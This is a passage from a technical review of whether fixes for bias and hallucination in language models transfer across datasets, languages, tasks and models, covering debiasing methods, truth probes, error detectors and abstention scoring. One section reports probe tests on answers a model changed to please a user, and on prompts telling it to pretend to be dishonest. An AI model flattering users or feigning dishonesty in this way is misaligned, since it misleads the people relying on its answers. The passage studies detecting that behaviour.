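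The four prompting methods warn the model about bias, ask it to reconsider its answer, have it rewrite the question first, or tell it to reason step by step about avoiding bias. Two of the training methods use StereoSet sentences directly. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the counter-stereotypes, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) also trains it to avoid the stereotypes. A third, Safe RLHF, rewards answers for being helpful and harmless. The last, called a task vector, trains a copy of the model to be biased and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model's weights.

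The table gives the percentage of BBQ answers that did not follow the stereotype, for the six open models and four of the methods.

| Model | No fix | Warning | Step-by-step reasoning | DPO | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 53 | 83 | 59 | 83 |
| Mistral 7B | 81 | 92 | 93 | 86 | 90 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44 | 47 | 87 | 43 | 65 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 54 | 74 | 62 | 61 | 94 |
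| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 47 | 57 | 96 | 54 | 50 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 50 | 61 | 92 | 46 | 47 |

On average, prompting did better than training in all six models and on both tests. The clearest exception is DeepSeek LLM, where the task vector beat every prompt on BBQ. But task vectors also lowered accuracy on a test of everyday cause and effect, from 94% to 79% in DeepSeek LLM and from 94% to 60% in Llama 3.1. The other training methods hardly changed accuracy on that test.

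The best prompt depended on the test. In Llama 3.1, the warning barely changed the score on BBQ but raised the score in conversations from 77% to 89%. Rewriting the question raised the BBQ score from 52% to 96%, but the conversation score only from 77% to 79%.

Xu and colleagues also trained models on one kind of bias and tested them on the nine kinds in BBQ, which include age, disability and nationality. DPO on gender examples alone did about as well as DPO on all four kinds of bias in StereoSet, but supervised fine-tuning carried over best when its examples covered every kind. This is the most direct evidence that a fix for one bias can help with others, although nearly all versions of both methods lowered the score in Qwen 2.5.

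The improvement may have carried over because the model learned to abstain more often. In Llama 3.1, DPO on all four kinds of bias raised the share of "unknown" answers from 25% to 37%. When the model did name someone, it chose the stereotyped person 66% of the time, up from 63% before training, so the whole improvement came from abstaining. Xu and colleagues do not give this breakdown for gender-only training, but its similar overall score could have the same cause.

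The correct answer to these questions is "unknown". BBQ also contains questions whose text identifies the right person, where "unknown" is wrong. Xu and colleagues left those out, so a model that answered "unknown" to every question they used would score 100%.

The same fix can appear to do harm on one measure and reduce bias on another. Safe RLHF reduced Mistral's score from 81% to 47% because the model almost stopped answering "unknown" and guessed instead. BBQ's original measure subtracts the percentage of counter-stereotyped answers from the percentage of stereotyped ones. On that measure, Mistral's bias fell slightly, from 7.7 points to 5.8, because its guesses were more evenly split between the two.

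### Giving the model a kinder personality

Many products give a chatbot a character. Feng, Fang and Evans (2026), in *The Illusion of Debiasing*, tested whether a kind or honest character makes a model treat groups more fairly. They told GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek V3.2 to act as someone high or low in one of six personality traits, such as agreeableness, then measured bias in three ways.

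No assigned personality consistently reduced bias on ambiguous BBQ questions, and some increased it. The worst case was Llama 3.1 playing a person low in honesty and humility. All its answers about physical appearance and social class followed the stereotype.

For the second measure, the models continued sentences about people from different groups. Feng and colleagues scored how positive each continuation was, from −1 to 1, and averaged the differences between groups. If a cheerful persona makes the text about every group 0.2 more positive, the tone improves but the gap between groups stays the same. The results roughly fit this pattern, as the gap did not change reliably in most of the 144 combinations of model, persona and subject.

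In the third test, the models paired words for social groups with positive or negative words. On a scale where 1 means every pairing follows the stereotype, the models scored 0.93–1.00 without a persona, and most personas did not change their scores.

The paper's subtitle says that personas redistribute bias. This best describes GPT-4o-mini, where some personas narrowed the gap between racial groups by about 0.1 and several widened the gap between religions by a similar amount. Elsewhere, personas left bias largely unchanged. Feng and colleagues used short personality descriptions that did not mention bias, so their results do not contradict the success of explicit anti-bias prompts in *BiasFreeBench*. They do suggest that a friendlier tone is poor evidence that a model treats groups more fairly.

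### From English to other languages

Most data for reducing bias is in English, so developers would save a lot of work if one round of English training also helped in other languages. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, began with seven models and 20 languages, only 12 of which had bias tests. They dropped three models that, even before any fix, often replied in the wrong language. They trained the other four (two Aya models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B) in English and tested them in the other languages.

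Supervised fine-tuning on Panda, a set of 95,000 sentences altered to counter bias, reduced bias in other languages on three benchmarks in nearly every case. It also sharply reduced the models' ability to answer general knowledge questions, to reply in the language of the prompt, and to vary their wording. DPO on 1,100 examples reduced bias on all three benchmarks only in the two Aya models, which their developers had deliberately trained on 23 languages. In those models, it made the text less fluent but more varied.

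Toxic language, such as insults and threats, followed a different pattern, with DPO reducing it in all four models and supervised fine-tuning on inoffensive text increasing it. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that whenever a fix for bias or toxicity carried over from English, at least one measure of language ability got worse. For example, Llama 3.1 continued a German prompt with toxic text before training and harmless text afterwards, but the harmless text was not in German.

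They also found that the best predictor of how much a language benefits was its share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages used here as a proxy for the models' training text. Toxicity fell more in languages with a larger share, with correlations of 0.4–0.6 in every model except the Aya models. For bias, the correlation was significant in only one model, perhaps because the test covered few languages. Similarity to English in grammar or language family did not predict how well either toxicity or bias reduction worked. For example, bias reduction worked poorly in Spanish, even though Spanish is close to languages where it worked well.

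Training Llama 3.1 on Panda mainly reduced age and gender bias in English, both of which Panda covers. In Dutch, Spanish and Turkish, most other kinds of bias fell too. The training may have reduced bias more broadly in those languages, but it also made the model less capable in them, and a less capable model can look less biased because its choices are closer to random.

The tests are mostly translations of American stereotypes, so a good result in Turkish shows that the model repeats fewer American stereotypes in Turkish. It reveals little about prejudices particular to Turkey.

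### Fixes that worked on new datasets and groups

Two methods did much better outside their training data. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents the first, BiasUnlearn. It trains the model to make StereoSet's stereotyped sentences less probable and their opposites more probable, while keeping it close to the original on unrelated text. If the SS for one kind of bias falls below 50 on a small development set, BiasUnlearn swaps the two sets of sentences for that kind to avoid creating the reverse bias.

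On StereoSet examples kept out of training, BiasUnlearn reduced the stereotype score (ideally 50) from 67.7 to 51.7 for Llama 3 8B and from 65.2 to 49.9 for Mistral 7B. Their language modelling scores fell by at most 1.4 points. These results suggest that a fix for bias need not damage something else. BiasUnlearn targets all four kinds of bias together and monitors each one, whereas Chand and colleagues targeted one kind at a time and did nothing to keep the others from getting worse.

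Liu and colleagues then tested the method on other datasets, including CrowS-Pairs, which, like StereoSet, compares the probabilities of a stereotyped sentence and a close variant. Llama's preference for religious stereotypes on CrowS-Pairs fell from 74% to 52%. But they used a version of the model from a different point in training here than for StereoSet, because the two datasets differ. A developer has to release one version, which might not do equally well on both.

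Liu and colleagues' tests of free text are more convincing because they use a very different format and the same version of the model as the StereoSet test. When Llama's chat version continued a text, the share of biased continuations about gender fell from 50% to 25%. In the FairMT-Bench conversations, biased answers about religion fell from 58% to 28%. This second result excludes refusals, so more frequent refusals alone can't explain the drop. The reported results of both tests cover gender, race and religion, which were all in the training data, so they are good evidence of transfer between datasets and formats, but not between groups.

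The fitted weights also transferred between versions of a model. Liu and colleagues trained them on a base model and added them, unchanged, to the chat version.

| Chat model | SS without a fix | SS with the base model's repair | SS with a direct repair | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 66.0 | 50.8 | 48.4 | 106% |
| Mistral 7B | 65.2 | 53.6 | 49.2 | 81% |

The retained share here is based on measuring bias as the distance from 50. These figures are high for artefact transfer, although the two versions of each model are closely related. Liu and colleagues added the repair after fine-tuning, so their experiment did not test their conclusion that models fine-tuned from an unbiased base model will also be essentially unbiased. In the RoBERTa experiments described earlier, where the models were fine-tuned after the repair, part of the benefit often disappeared.

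*Open-DeBias* (Rani, Singh and colleagues, 2025) provides the better test of new groups. Its adapters were trained on 500 BBQ questions for each of five kinds of bias: age, gender, disability, religion and social class. The model, DeBERTa, is an older type that selects answers instead of writing text. On ambiguous questions about four kinds of bias that were not in the training data, it was right 95–100% of the time, compared with 37–59% for an earlier debiasing method. It was also right 91–99% of the time when the text did supply the answer, so it had not simply learned to say "unknown" every time.

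A multilingual model trained on the English questions also improved on ambiguous questions in a Korean version of BBQ. Accuracy rose from 70% to 89% for race and from 53% to 71% for nationality, neither of which was in the training data.

However, the new questions have the same form as the old ones. In each, the model must decide whether a short text identifies one of the people, and choose "unknown" if it doesn't. A model can learn that rule from questions about age and apply it to nationality without changing what it associates with any nationality. The rule is valuable for a product that answers questions about documents, but it would help less in a task where the model has to choose between people or write about them.

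The results on other formats fit this explanation. With Open-DeBias, RoBERTa's stereotype score on StereoSet moved only from 56 to 55. On CrowS-Pairs, its average distance from the ideal of 50 fell from 17.6 to 9.8 points, but some biases changed direction. Its preference for stereotypes about age went from 67% to 34%, almost as far from 50% as before. Rani and colleagues name open-ended answers as an area for further work.

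### What stereotype tests can show about decisions

Meade and colleagues point out that StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs can show that a model has a bias but not that it has none. Large biases may cancel out to give an average of 50. For example, a model that always preferred the stereotype about Muslims and the opposite of the stereotype about Christians could score a perfect 50 for religion. Chand and colleagues also cite criticism that some StereoSet examples contain errors or describe harmless associations.

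Different tests can also rank the same models differently. Among the seven models that Neplenbroek and colleagues examined before training, Gemma 2 9B had the strongest preference for stereotypes on CrowS-Pairs in languages other than English, but it was the least biased on multilingual BBQ questions.

The decisions a model makes in use differ even more from these tests, since they usually depend on much more than a person's group. Making "He doesn't speak English" and "He went to college and is a teacher" equally probable after the word "Hispanic" does not guarantee that Hispanic applicants will get interviews at the same rate as other applicants.

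These tests are more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If a model's score for religion gets worse after a fix for gender, the developer has good reason to check how the application treats religious groups, but an improved score is not a good reason to skip that check. A direct test of side effects, which none of these seven studies ran, would apply a fix for race to a CV screener and then compare interview rates by age, religion and disability.

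## Whether one internal signal of error works across tasks and models

Hallucination would be much easier to reduce across tasks if a model internally represented "this answer is wrong" in the same way whether the question was about history, drug doses or arithmetic. One probe could then flag false answers in every product built on the model, and one edit could make them rarer, much as an edit along a race direction can even out hiring decisions. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trace this hope to Azaria and Mitchell (2023). Their classifiers, trained on a model's activations for true and false statements about several subjects, also worked on a subject left out of their training.

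### How a correctness probe works

To train a probe, researchers have a model answer many questions, label each answer as right or wrong, and record the activations h at a chosen point, usually near the end of the answer. The probe then estimates

P(correct) = σ(⟨θ, h⟩ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The weights θ contain one number for each coordinate of h, and b moves all the scores up or down. Training chooses θ and b to minimise

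average of log(1 + e^(−y(⟨θ, h⟩ + b))) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

where y is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The first term is large when the probe is confident but mistaken, and the second discourages very large weights.

In a two-dimensional example, let θ = (3, 4) and b = −5. An answer with activations (1, 0.5) scores 3 + 2 − 5 = 0, which σ converts to a 50% chance of being correct. The direction of θ is the supposed truth direction, and steering adds a multiple of it to the activations:

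h′ = h + αθ/‖θ‖

With α = 0.5, the activations move to (1.3, 0.9). The probe's score rises to 2.5, which corresponds to a 92% chance that the answer is correct. Steering towards "correct" always raises this score, but it makes the answer more accurate only if the model's later layers use that direction to produce the answer.

Most of the experiments below measure detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1 and a random one has 0.5. A detector below 0.5 tends to rate right answers as more suspicious than wrong ones.

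### Probes trained on seven datasets

Azizian and colleagues trained probes on Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained one probe on each of seven datasets and tested it on the other six. The datasets were three of general facts (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), one of reading comprehension, one of biology questions and two of arithmetic word problems. The probes for general facts worked on one another's datasets, but performance dropped sharply in most other transfers. Transfer was especially poor for the biology and arithmetic datasets.

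To find out why, they compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = ⟨u, v⟩ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Suppose the truth direction is (1, 0) for trivia, (0.6, 0.8) for biology and (0, 1) for arithmetic. Trivia and arithmetic have a similarity of 0. If the activations for right and wrong sums differ only in the second coordinate, the trivia probe gives them all the same score. Trivia and biology have a similarity of 0.6, so moving an activation one unit along the biology direction moves it only 0.6 units along the trivia direction. The trivia probe therefore picks up only part of the biology signal, and other differences between answers can easily obscure that part.

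In the experiment, most pairs of probes had a similarity below 0.5, while the probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transferred well, had a similarity above 0.7. The word "orthogonal" in the paper's title is still too strong. Qwen's activations have 3,584 coordinates, and two random directions in that space typically have a similarity about 0.02 above or below zero, so a similarity of 0.3 would suggest some shared structure.

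Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which use as few coordinates as possible and were about as accurate as the ordinary ones. Most pairs of probes shared less than 15% of their coordinates, compared with more than 30% for the TriviaQA and Natural Questions pair. This low overlap doesn't prove that the probes rely on different signals, because when several coordinates carry the same information, sparse training may keep any one of them.

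A probe trained on a mixture of six datasets did not work well on the seventh. A more complex detector made of 16 small networks did not work well either, even when the researchers tuned its settings on the seventh dataset. They also used data from the seventh dataset to find the best weighted sum of the other six datasets' directions, but this performed worse than a probe trained directly on the seventh.

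However, a probe trained on all seven datasets did almost as well on each one as a probe trained on that dataset alone. One probe can therefore cover several tasks if its training includes them all. But a general mitigation also has to work in applications its developer did not foresee, and the probes trained on mixtures of datasets failed on tasks outside their training.

Six datasets may be too few. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) cites earlier work in which probes generalised better after training on more than 40 varied datasets. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) also cites a gain from joint training, but describes transfer between datasets as challenging and notes that paraphrases and typos can disrupt a probe.

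### A shared direction that ordinary training can miss

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that a probe's failure in a new domain does not prove that the domains share no truth direction. A probe trained on one domain may mix a general signal with a local one and rely too much on the local one. They tested this mainly in Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than those in Azizian and colleagues' study, with true and false statements of five kinds:

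- definitions, such as "A triangle has three sides";
- facts about the world;
- logical inferences;
- facts within fiction, such as who carried the ring to Mordor;
- accounts of ethical or unethical behaviour.

A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. The same probes almost completely failed in two other tests, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In one, the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against the user's request. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each, including these two.

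This result does not necessarily contradict Azizian and colleagues, because the joint probe was trained on examples from every domain in which Ying and colleagues tested it, and Azizian and colleagues also got good results under that condition. Ying and colleagues' new finding is strong transfer between the five kinds of statement, but this may depend on how easy the statements were. A model's internal state can show that "water boils at 50°C at sea level" is false without showing that the model's own guess about an obscure date is wrong. Azizian and colleagues tested whether errors in a model's own answers can be detected, which matters more for catching hallucinations.

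Ying and colleagues also found a better way to compare directions. Activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along most others, and a probe's weights on the directions that hardly vary have little effect on its scores. Their measure, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, takes this into account:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. Take two probes, u = (1, 3) and v = (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine similarity is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they look nearly opposite. But if the first coordinate has a variance of 1, the second has a variance of 0.01 and the two are uncorrelated, the new measure gives (1 − 0.09)/(1 + 0.09) = 0.83. The two probes would rank most answers in much the same order.

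The new measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between Ying and colleagues' datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary measure. A low score on the ordinary measure can therefore make two probes seem more different than they are. But this doesn't account for the drops in accuracy that Azizian and colleagues measured directly.

A developer's post-training can also change which signals transfer. In the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had an AUROC of 0.74 for detecting answers changed to please the user. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for 70B and 0.59 for 8B.

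### Probes that depend on the prompt

Poulis and colleagues showed that the truth direction also depends on the text around a statement. They gave four models with 2–9 billion weights either a bare statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", or the same statement after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the truth directions under the two prompts were almost perpendicular. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions, so the change seems to come from asking the model to judge the statement at all.

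Probes trained on bare statements often did worse when a question about correctness was added, especially on statements that require counting. A developer's probe could therefore become less reliable when an application builder adds an instruction to check facts, even if the instruction makes the model more accurate. Adding the question can also improve transfer. A probe trained on two-step sums transferred only weakly to simple facts in bare statements, but reached an AUROC of 0.96 when both the sums and the facts came with the question.

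Whether a probe worked on negated statements also depended on the layer. In early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe that was nearly perfect on statements like "Paris is in France" almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones, such as "Paris is not in Australia". It had apparently learned a mixture of truth and the presence of "not". In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of statement.

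A probe can work poorly on harder tasks even within one subject. One trained on whether two cities are in the same country scored only 0.57 on statements about how many of five cities are in a given country. A probe trained on the counting statements scored 0.82, so the model's activations contained a usable signal that the first probe did not detect. Poulis and colleagues tested statements supplied to the model rather than answers it had written. Their harder statements were also longer, which may account for part of the drop.

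### "Hallucination neurons" in new domains

In some models, fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in the feed-forward layers are enough to predict errors on trivia questions. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) looked for such neurons in five open models with 3–8 billion weights, across six domains: trivia, law, finance, school science, moral judgement and flaws in computer code. They measured how much each neuron contributes to the model's output, trained a sparse classifier on these contributions in one domain, and tested how well it predicted errors in all six.

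The classifier's average AUROC was 0.783 in the domain used for training and 0.563 in a new one. A random detector scores 0.5, so the classifier kept only 22% (0.063/0.283) of its advantage over chance. Vaddi and Vaddi describe the drop as a loss of about 28% of the classifier's discriminative power, but they measure from an AUROC of zero.

Law and science were a partial exception, with an average AUROC of 0.70 from law to science and 0.72 in the other direction. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both require structured reasoning. Other transfers scored below chance. In Nemotron-Mini 4B, for example, a classifier trained on code scored 0.21 on moral judgement, so it usually rated the model's right answers as more likely to be wrong than its actual errors.

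Vaddi and Vaddi take the results below chance as evidence that some neurons signal errors in one domain and correct answers in another. The Nemotron example is weak evidence for this, because its code classifier scored only 0.56 on code and so had learned little that could transfer. The format of the questions could also explain the results. If a model errs on one yes-or-no task mainly by answering "yes", a classifier can predict its errors just by detecting "yes". On a task where the model errs mainly by answering "no", that classifier would rank the answers backwards. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* guards against such shortcuts by balancing its training labels so that the answer alone doesn't predict whether it is correct.

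The classifier's selection of neurons is not very stable either. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained a classifier on the same data with a different random seed, on average only 47% of the neurons selected by either version were selected by both. Finding different neurons in a new domain is therefore not enough to show that the model produces errors there by a different mechanism, and the drop in AUROC is better evidence of this.

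### When errors are common in one domain and rare in another

A probe with the right direction can still fail in a new domain if errors are much more or less frequent there. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detectors on four small models with 1.5–3 billion weights. The detectors use methods such as comparing several answers to the same question or checking an answer's claims against documents, rather than internal activations. The four models together gave 200 answers to questions from each of three sources. They got 186 wrong (93%) on TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions, and 5 wrong (2.5%) on ARC-Challenge, which has multiple-choice questions from school science.

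Suppose a detector is equally good on both sets. At one fixed threshold, it flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones.

| | TruthfulQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 186 | 5 |
| Right answers | 14 | 195 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 149 | 4 |
| Right answers flagged | 3 | 39 |
| Share of flagged answers that are wrong | 98% | 9% |
| Share of unflagged answers that are wrong | 77% | 1% |

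On ARC-Challenge, 39 of the 43 warnings are false alarms, so users would soon learn to ignore them. On TruthfulQA, almost every warning is justified, but 37 of the 48 answers shown without a warning are wrong. The standard for issuing a warning needs to be much stricter on ARC-Challenge and much looser on TruthfulQA.

In a probe, b can make this adjustment. The odds of an error are 186 to 14 on TruthfulQA and 5 to 195 on ARC-Challenge, with natural logarithms of 2.59 and −3.66. A probe whose direction worked equally well on both sets would therefore need a b that is 6.25 lower on ARC-Challenge. If the TruthfulQA probe were used there unchanged, it would give an answer with no evidence either way an estimated 93% chance of being wrong, when the true figure is 2.5%.

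Cherif used F1, which combines the share of warnings that are justified with the share of errors caught, to measure the effect of moving thresholds between datasets. Averaged over the six detectors, the thresholds chosen on TruthfulQA scored 0.85 there and 0.06 on ARC-Challenge. These scores mostly reflect how common errors are in each dataset, since flagging every answer would score 0.96 on TruthfulQA and 0.05 on ARC-Challenge. The detectors' scores still confirm that a threshold suited to one application can be useless in another, although the ARC-Challenge result is based on only five errors.

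A builder can fix this by labelling some of the application's own answers and resetting the threshold, which is less work than training a new probe. Labelling takes longer when errors are rare. At an error rate of 2.5%, the builder would have to label about 2,000 answers to find 50 wrong ones.

Azizian and colleagues tried to choose thresholds that would accept at most 30% of wrong answers in a domain for which they had no labels. With default thresholds, their probes accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. A method designed for multiple tasks reduced the average to 9%, but it also reduced the share of right answers accepted from 52% to 24%. If half of 1,000 answers were right, the default thresholds would accept 260 right answers and 170 wrong ones, while the multi-task method would accept 120 right and 45 wrong. A larger share of the accepted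 answers would be right, but about three-quarters of all right answers would be rejected.

### Moving a detector to another model

In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained three standard detectors on each of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Ministral 3 8B. The three models' activations have the same number of coordinates, so a detector trained on one can run on another without conversion. Each detector worked well on its own model but performed close to chance on the other two.

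The coordinates of one model do not correspond to those of another, so this failure does not show that the models represent errors differently. Sadeghi and Becker used a fitted linear map to move probes between models, but Deng and colleagues did not test such a map.

Their own detector, CHORD, relies on relations among a model's activations, on the theory that these differ less between models than the coordinates do. In the same way, rotating a map changes the coordinates of every city but leaves the distances between cities the same. CHORD works in four steps:

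1. It takes the activations for selected words of the answer in selected layers and divides them into blocks.
2. For each pair of blocks, it calculates how similar their contents are and how far apart they are in the text and in the network.
3. A trained network combines the blocks and their relations into an estimate of whether the answer is true.
4. During training, each update also has to help on a model that was left out of that update, which discourages signals peculiar to one model.

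Deng and colleagues tested CHORD on eight models from three families, using seven benchmarks that cover factual questions, conversation, mathematics, code and software tool use. In the main test, they trained it on two families and tested it on the third. In a separate test, they kept the model the same, trained CHORD on six benchmarks and tested it on the seventh. The table gives the average AUROC.

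| Detector | New model family | New benchmark, same model |
|---|---|---|
| Four older trained detectors | 0.50–0.52 | 0.64–0.68 |
| InterrogateLLM, which needs no training | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| CHORD | 0.80 | 0.78 |

CHORD had the best score in all 56 combinations of model and benchmark in the main test. Without its fourth step, which trains it explicitly for transfer, its average score fell to 0.73, barely better than InterrogateLLM, so much of the gain depends on that step. Code was the hardest task, with an average score of 0.73.

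The older detectors did better on a new benchmark than on a new model, which suggests that unfamiliar coordinates caused much of their failure in the main test. Deng and colleagues never changed the model and the benchmark at the same time, as a developer would when adopting a new model for a new task. CHORD also needs access to activations, which customers of a closed model lack.

### Detectors that read the text

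A detector can avoid the problem of unfamiliar coordinates by reading the model's answer instead of its activations. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained one to mark the exact fragments of a solution that contain an error. They trained it on mathematical solutions that GPT-4o-mini wrote and four other models checked for mistakes. Many of the errors are faulty reasoning steps rather than invented facts.

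The detector worked about as well on solutions by Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen 2.5 7B, although it had not been trained on text from either model. Min and colleagues changed nothing in the detector, so this is good evidence of artefact transfer. The detector did worse on solutions by Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one set of mathematics problems, its F1 score for finding faulty fragments was 41 out of 100 for Gemini's solutions, compared with 65 for GPT-4o-mini's.

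The detector also did poorly on computer code, scoring 49 and 41 on two sets of programs by GPT-4o-mini. Min and colleagues then retrained it with additional code from both models and mathematics by Gemini. The two code scores rose to 74 and 70, and the score on GPT-4o-mini's mathematics did not fall. The score on Gemini's mathematics rose only from 41 to 42. More varied data helped the detector with a new task but barely helped with a new model, so Gemini's mistakes may be harder to locate for reasons other than an unfamiliar style.

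### Finding errors and preventing them

All the results so far concern detecting errors. How well a signal detects errors is a poor predictor of whether editing the model would prevent them.

To test this, Vaddi and Vaddi set the activity of the selected neurons in three models to zero or multiplied it by up to three while the models answered 200 new questions in each domain. Switching the neurons off in the domain where they had been found changed the error rate by only 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The neurons predicted errors but apparently did little to cause them. Switching them off in other domains also had practically no effect, although Vaddi and Vaddi warn that suppressing the wrong neurons in a new domain could increase hallucination.

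Ying and colleagues found a similar mismatch. Steering along a domain-specific direction made the model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Steering along the most general direction slightly worsened performance, even though that direction distinguished true statements from false ones in every domain. For a developer who wants a single edit for all applications, this is more discouraging than the failed probes, because a general signal existed but wasn't useful for steering.

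An edit can also reduce errors without relying on a probe. Ali, Zoabi and colleagues (2026), in *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression*, worked with models that describe images and sometimes mention objects that are not there. They took pairs of captions for the same image, one accurate and one with invented content, and recorded the activations for both. For each of many directions j, they calculated how much the accurate captions vary along it (τⱼ²) and how much the two captions in a pair differ along it (λⱼ). The filter then multiplies the activations along that direction by

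gⱼ = (τⱼ² / (τⱼ² + λⱼ))^α

When the exponent α is 1, a direction where τⱼ² is 9 and λⱼ is 1 keeps 90% of its strength, and a direction with those values swapped keeps 10%. Ali and colleagues chose much larger exponents, from 10 to 60, depending on the model. The first direction keeps only 35% of its strength at 10 and almost none at 60, so only directions with very little distortion keep most of their strength. They built the filter into the model's weights, so it doesn't slow the model down.

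In three models from 2023, adding the filter reduced the share of captions with invented objects from 17–21% to 15–17%, with the same method of generating text. For one of the models, LLaVA-1.5, the improvement was no larger than the variation between runs. In a separate test on MiniGPT-4, the filter reduced the share from 23% to 13%, and simpler edits did much worse. Subtracting only the average difference between the two kinds of caption, which resembles the edit that worked for race in hiring, reduced it to 22%.

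Ali and colleagues chose the filter's settings on 100 photographs and then used them unchanged on two other tests. In the first, the model must say whether a particular object is in a picture. The pictures come from the same collection as the original 100, so mainly the form of the question was new. On the hardest questions, the filter raised mPLUG-Owl2's accuracy only from 68.3% to 69.7% with standard text generation. The second test also covers landmarks, celebrities and printed text. The filter had the best overall results of the methods compared on this test, for both models with reported overall results.

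The method was also applied to Dream 7B, a text model, in conversations where each reply should follow a supplied passage. According to an automated judge, the share of replies unfaithful to the passage fell from 86% to 75%. This is transfer of the method rather than of a specific filter, since the filter depends on each model's own activations.

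## Whether training a model to be accurate or to abstain works in every domain

Developers can also reduce hallucination by training a model to get more facts right or to abstain when it is likely to be wrong. Either kind of training could work in one domain and fail in another. A model that has learned when to abstain on trivia may still answer questions about case law that it should decline. Abstaining too readily also means withholding answers the model would have got right.

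### Why pre-training leaves more errors in some domains

The proof by Kalai and colleagues that pre-training produces errors also indicates where to expect them. They compare writing a true statement with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is true. Their test mixes equal numbers of true statements and plausible false ones, and counts the model as judging a statement true if it gives that statement a high enough probability. They then show that

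error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that is usually small after pre-training. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is about 1/364, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the model misjudges 10% of the statements about birthdays, at least about 20% of the birthdays it writes will be wrong.

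For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate depends on how often each fact appears in the training text. A film star's birthday may appear on thousands of pages and a local painter's on only one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has only been pre-trained to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. By the same reasoning, a model should make more errors in a field full of obscure facts than in a well-documented one, which leaves more for any later training against hallucination to correct.

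### A penalty for wrong answers

Because the usual scoring rewards guessing, Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers that depends on the confidence threshold, t, stated in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is p, then

expected score from answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is positive only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model with 80% confidence should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. At 70% confidence it should abstain, because its expected score would be 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but their formula gives 3.) The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 50% and 9 at 90%. At a threshold of zero there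 is no penalty, which is the usual scoring.

Some exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have also deducted marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the question because the best amount of guessing depends on it. Without a stated threshold, a model that guesses freely scores higher than a cautious one if the penalty is small, but lower if it is large. A model that can follow any stated threshold could score highest at all of them. Kalai and colleagues call this ability *behavioural calibration*, and an evaluator can check it by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing how often the model is right and wrong.

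Behavioural calibration could therefore be a general property of a shared model, while the right threshold depends on the application. The table shows a hypothetical model that answers 200 questions. It is 95% sure of 100 answers, 80% sure of 60 and 40% sure of 40, and these confidence levels match how often it is right.

| Threshold | Questions answered | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
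| 0 (always guess) | 200 | 159 | 41 |
| 75% | 160 | 143 | 17 |
| 90% | 100 | 95 | 5 |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 90% removes 36 wrong answers, but it also removes 64 right ones. A pharmacy might accept that loss, but it would ruin a quiz game. A model trained to use the 90% threshold everywhere would therefore withhold too many right answers in the quiz.

The same threshold can do harm in a domain where the model is overconfident. Suppose that for drug doses, the answers this model rates at 95% are right only 80% of the time. At a threshold of 90%, it would give these answers, and out of 100 such answers, 80 would be right and 20 wrong. With a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer, its score would be 80 − 180 = −100, so the pharmacy would be better off if the model never answered.

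Models do not always follow even a simple request to abstain. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### How further training changes accuracy and abstention

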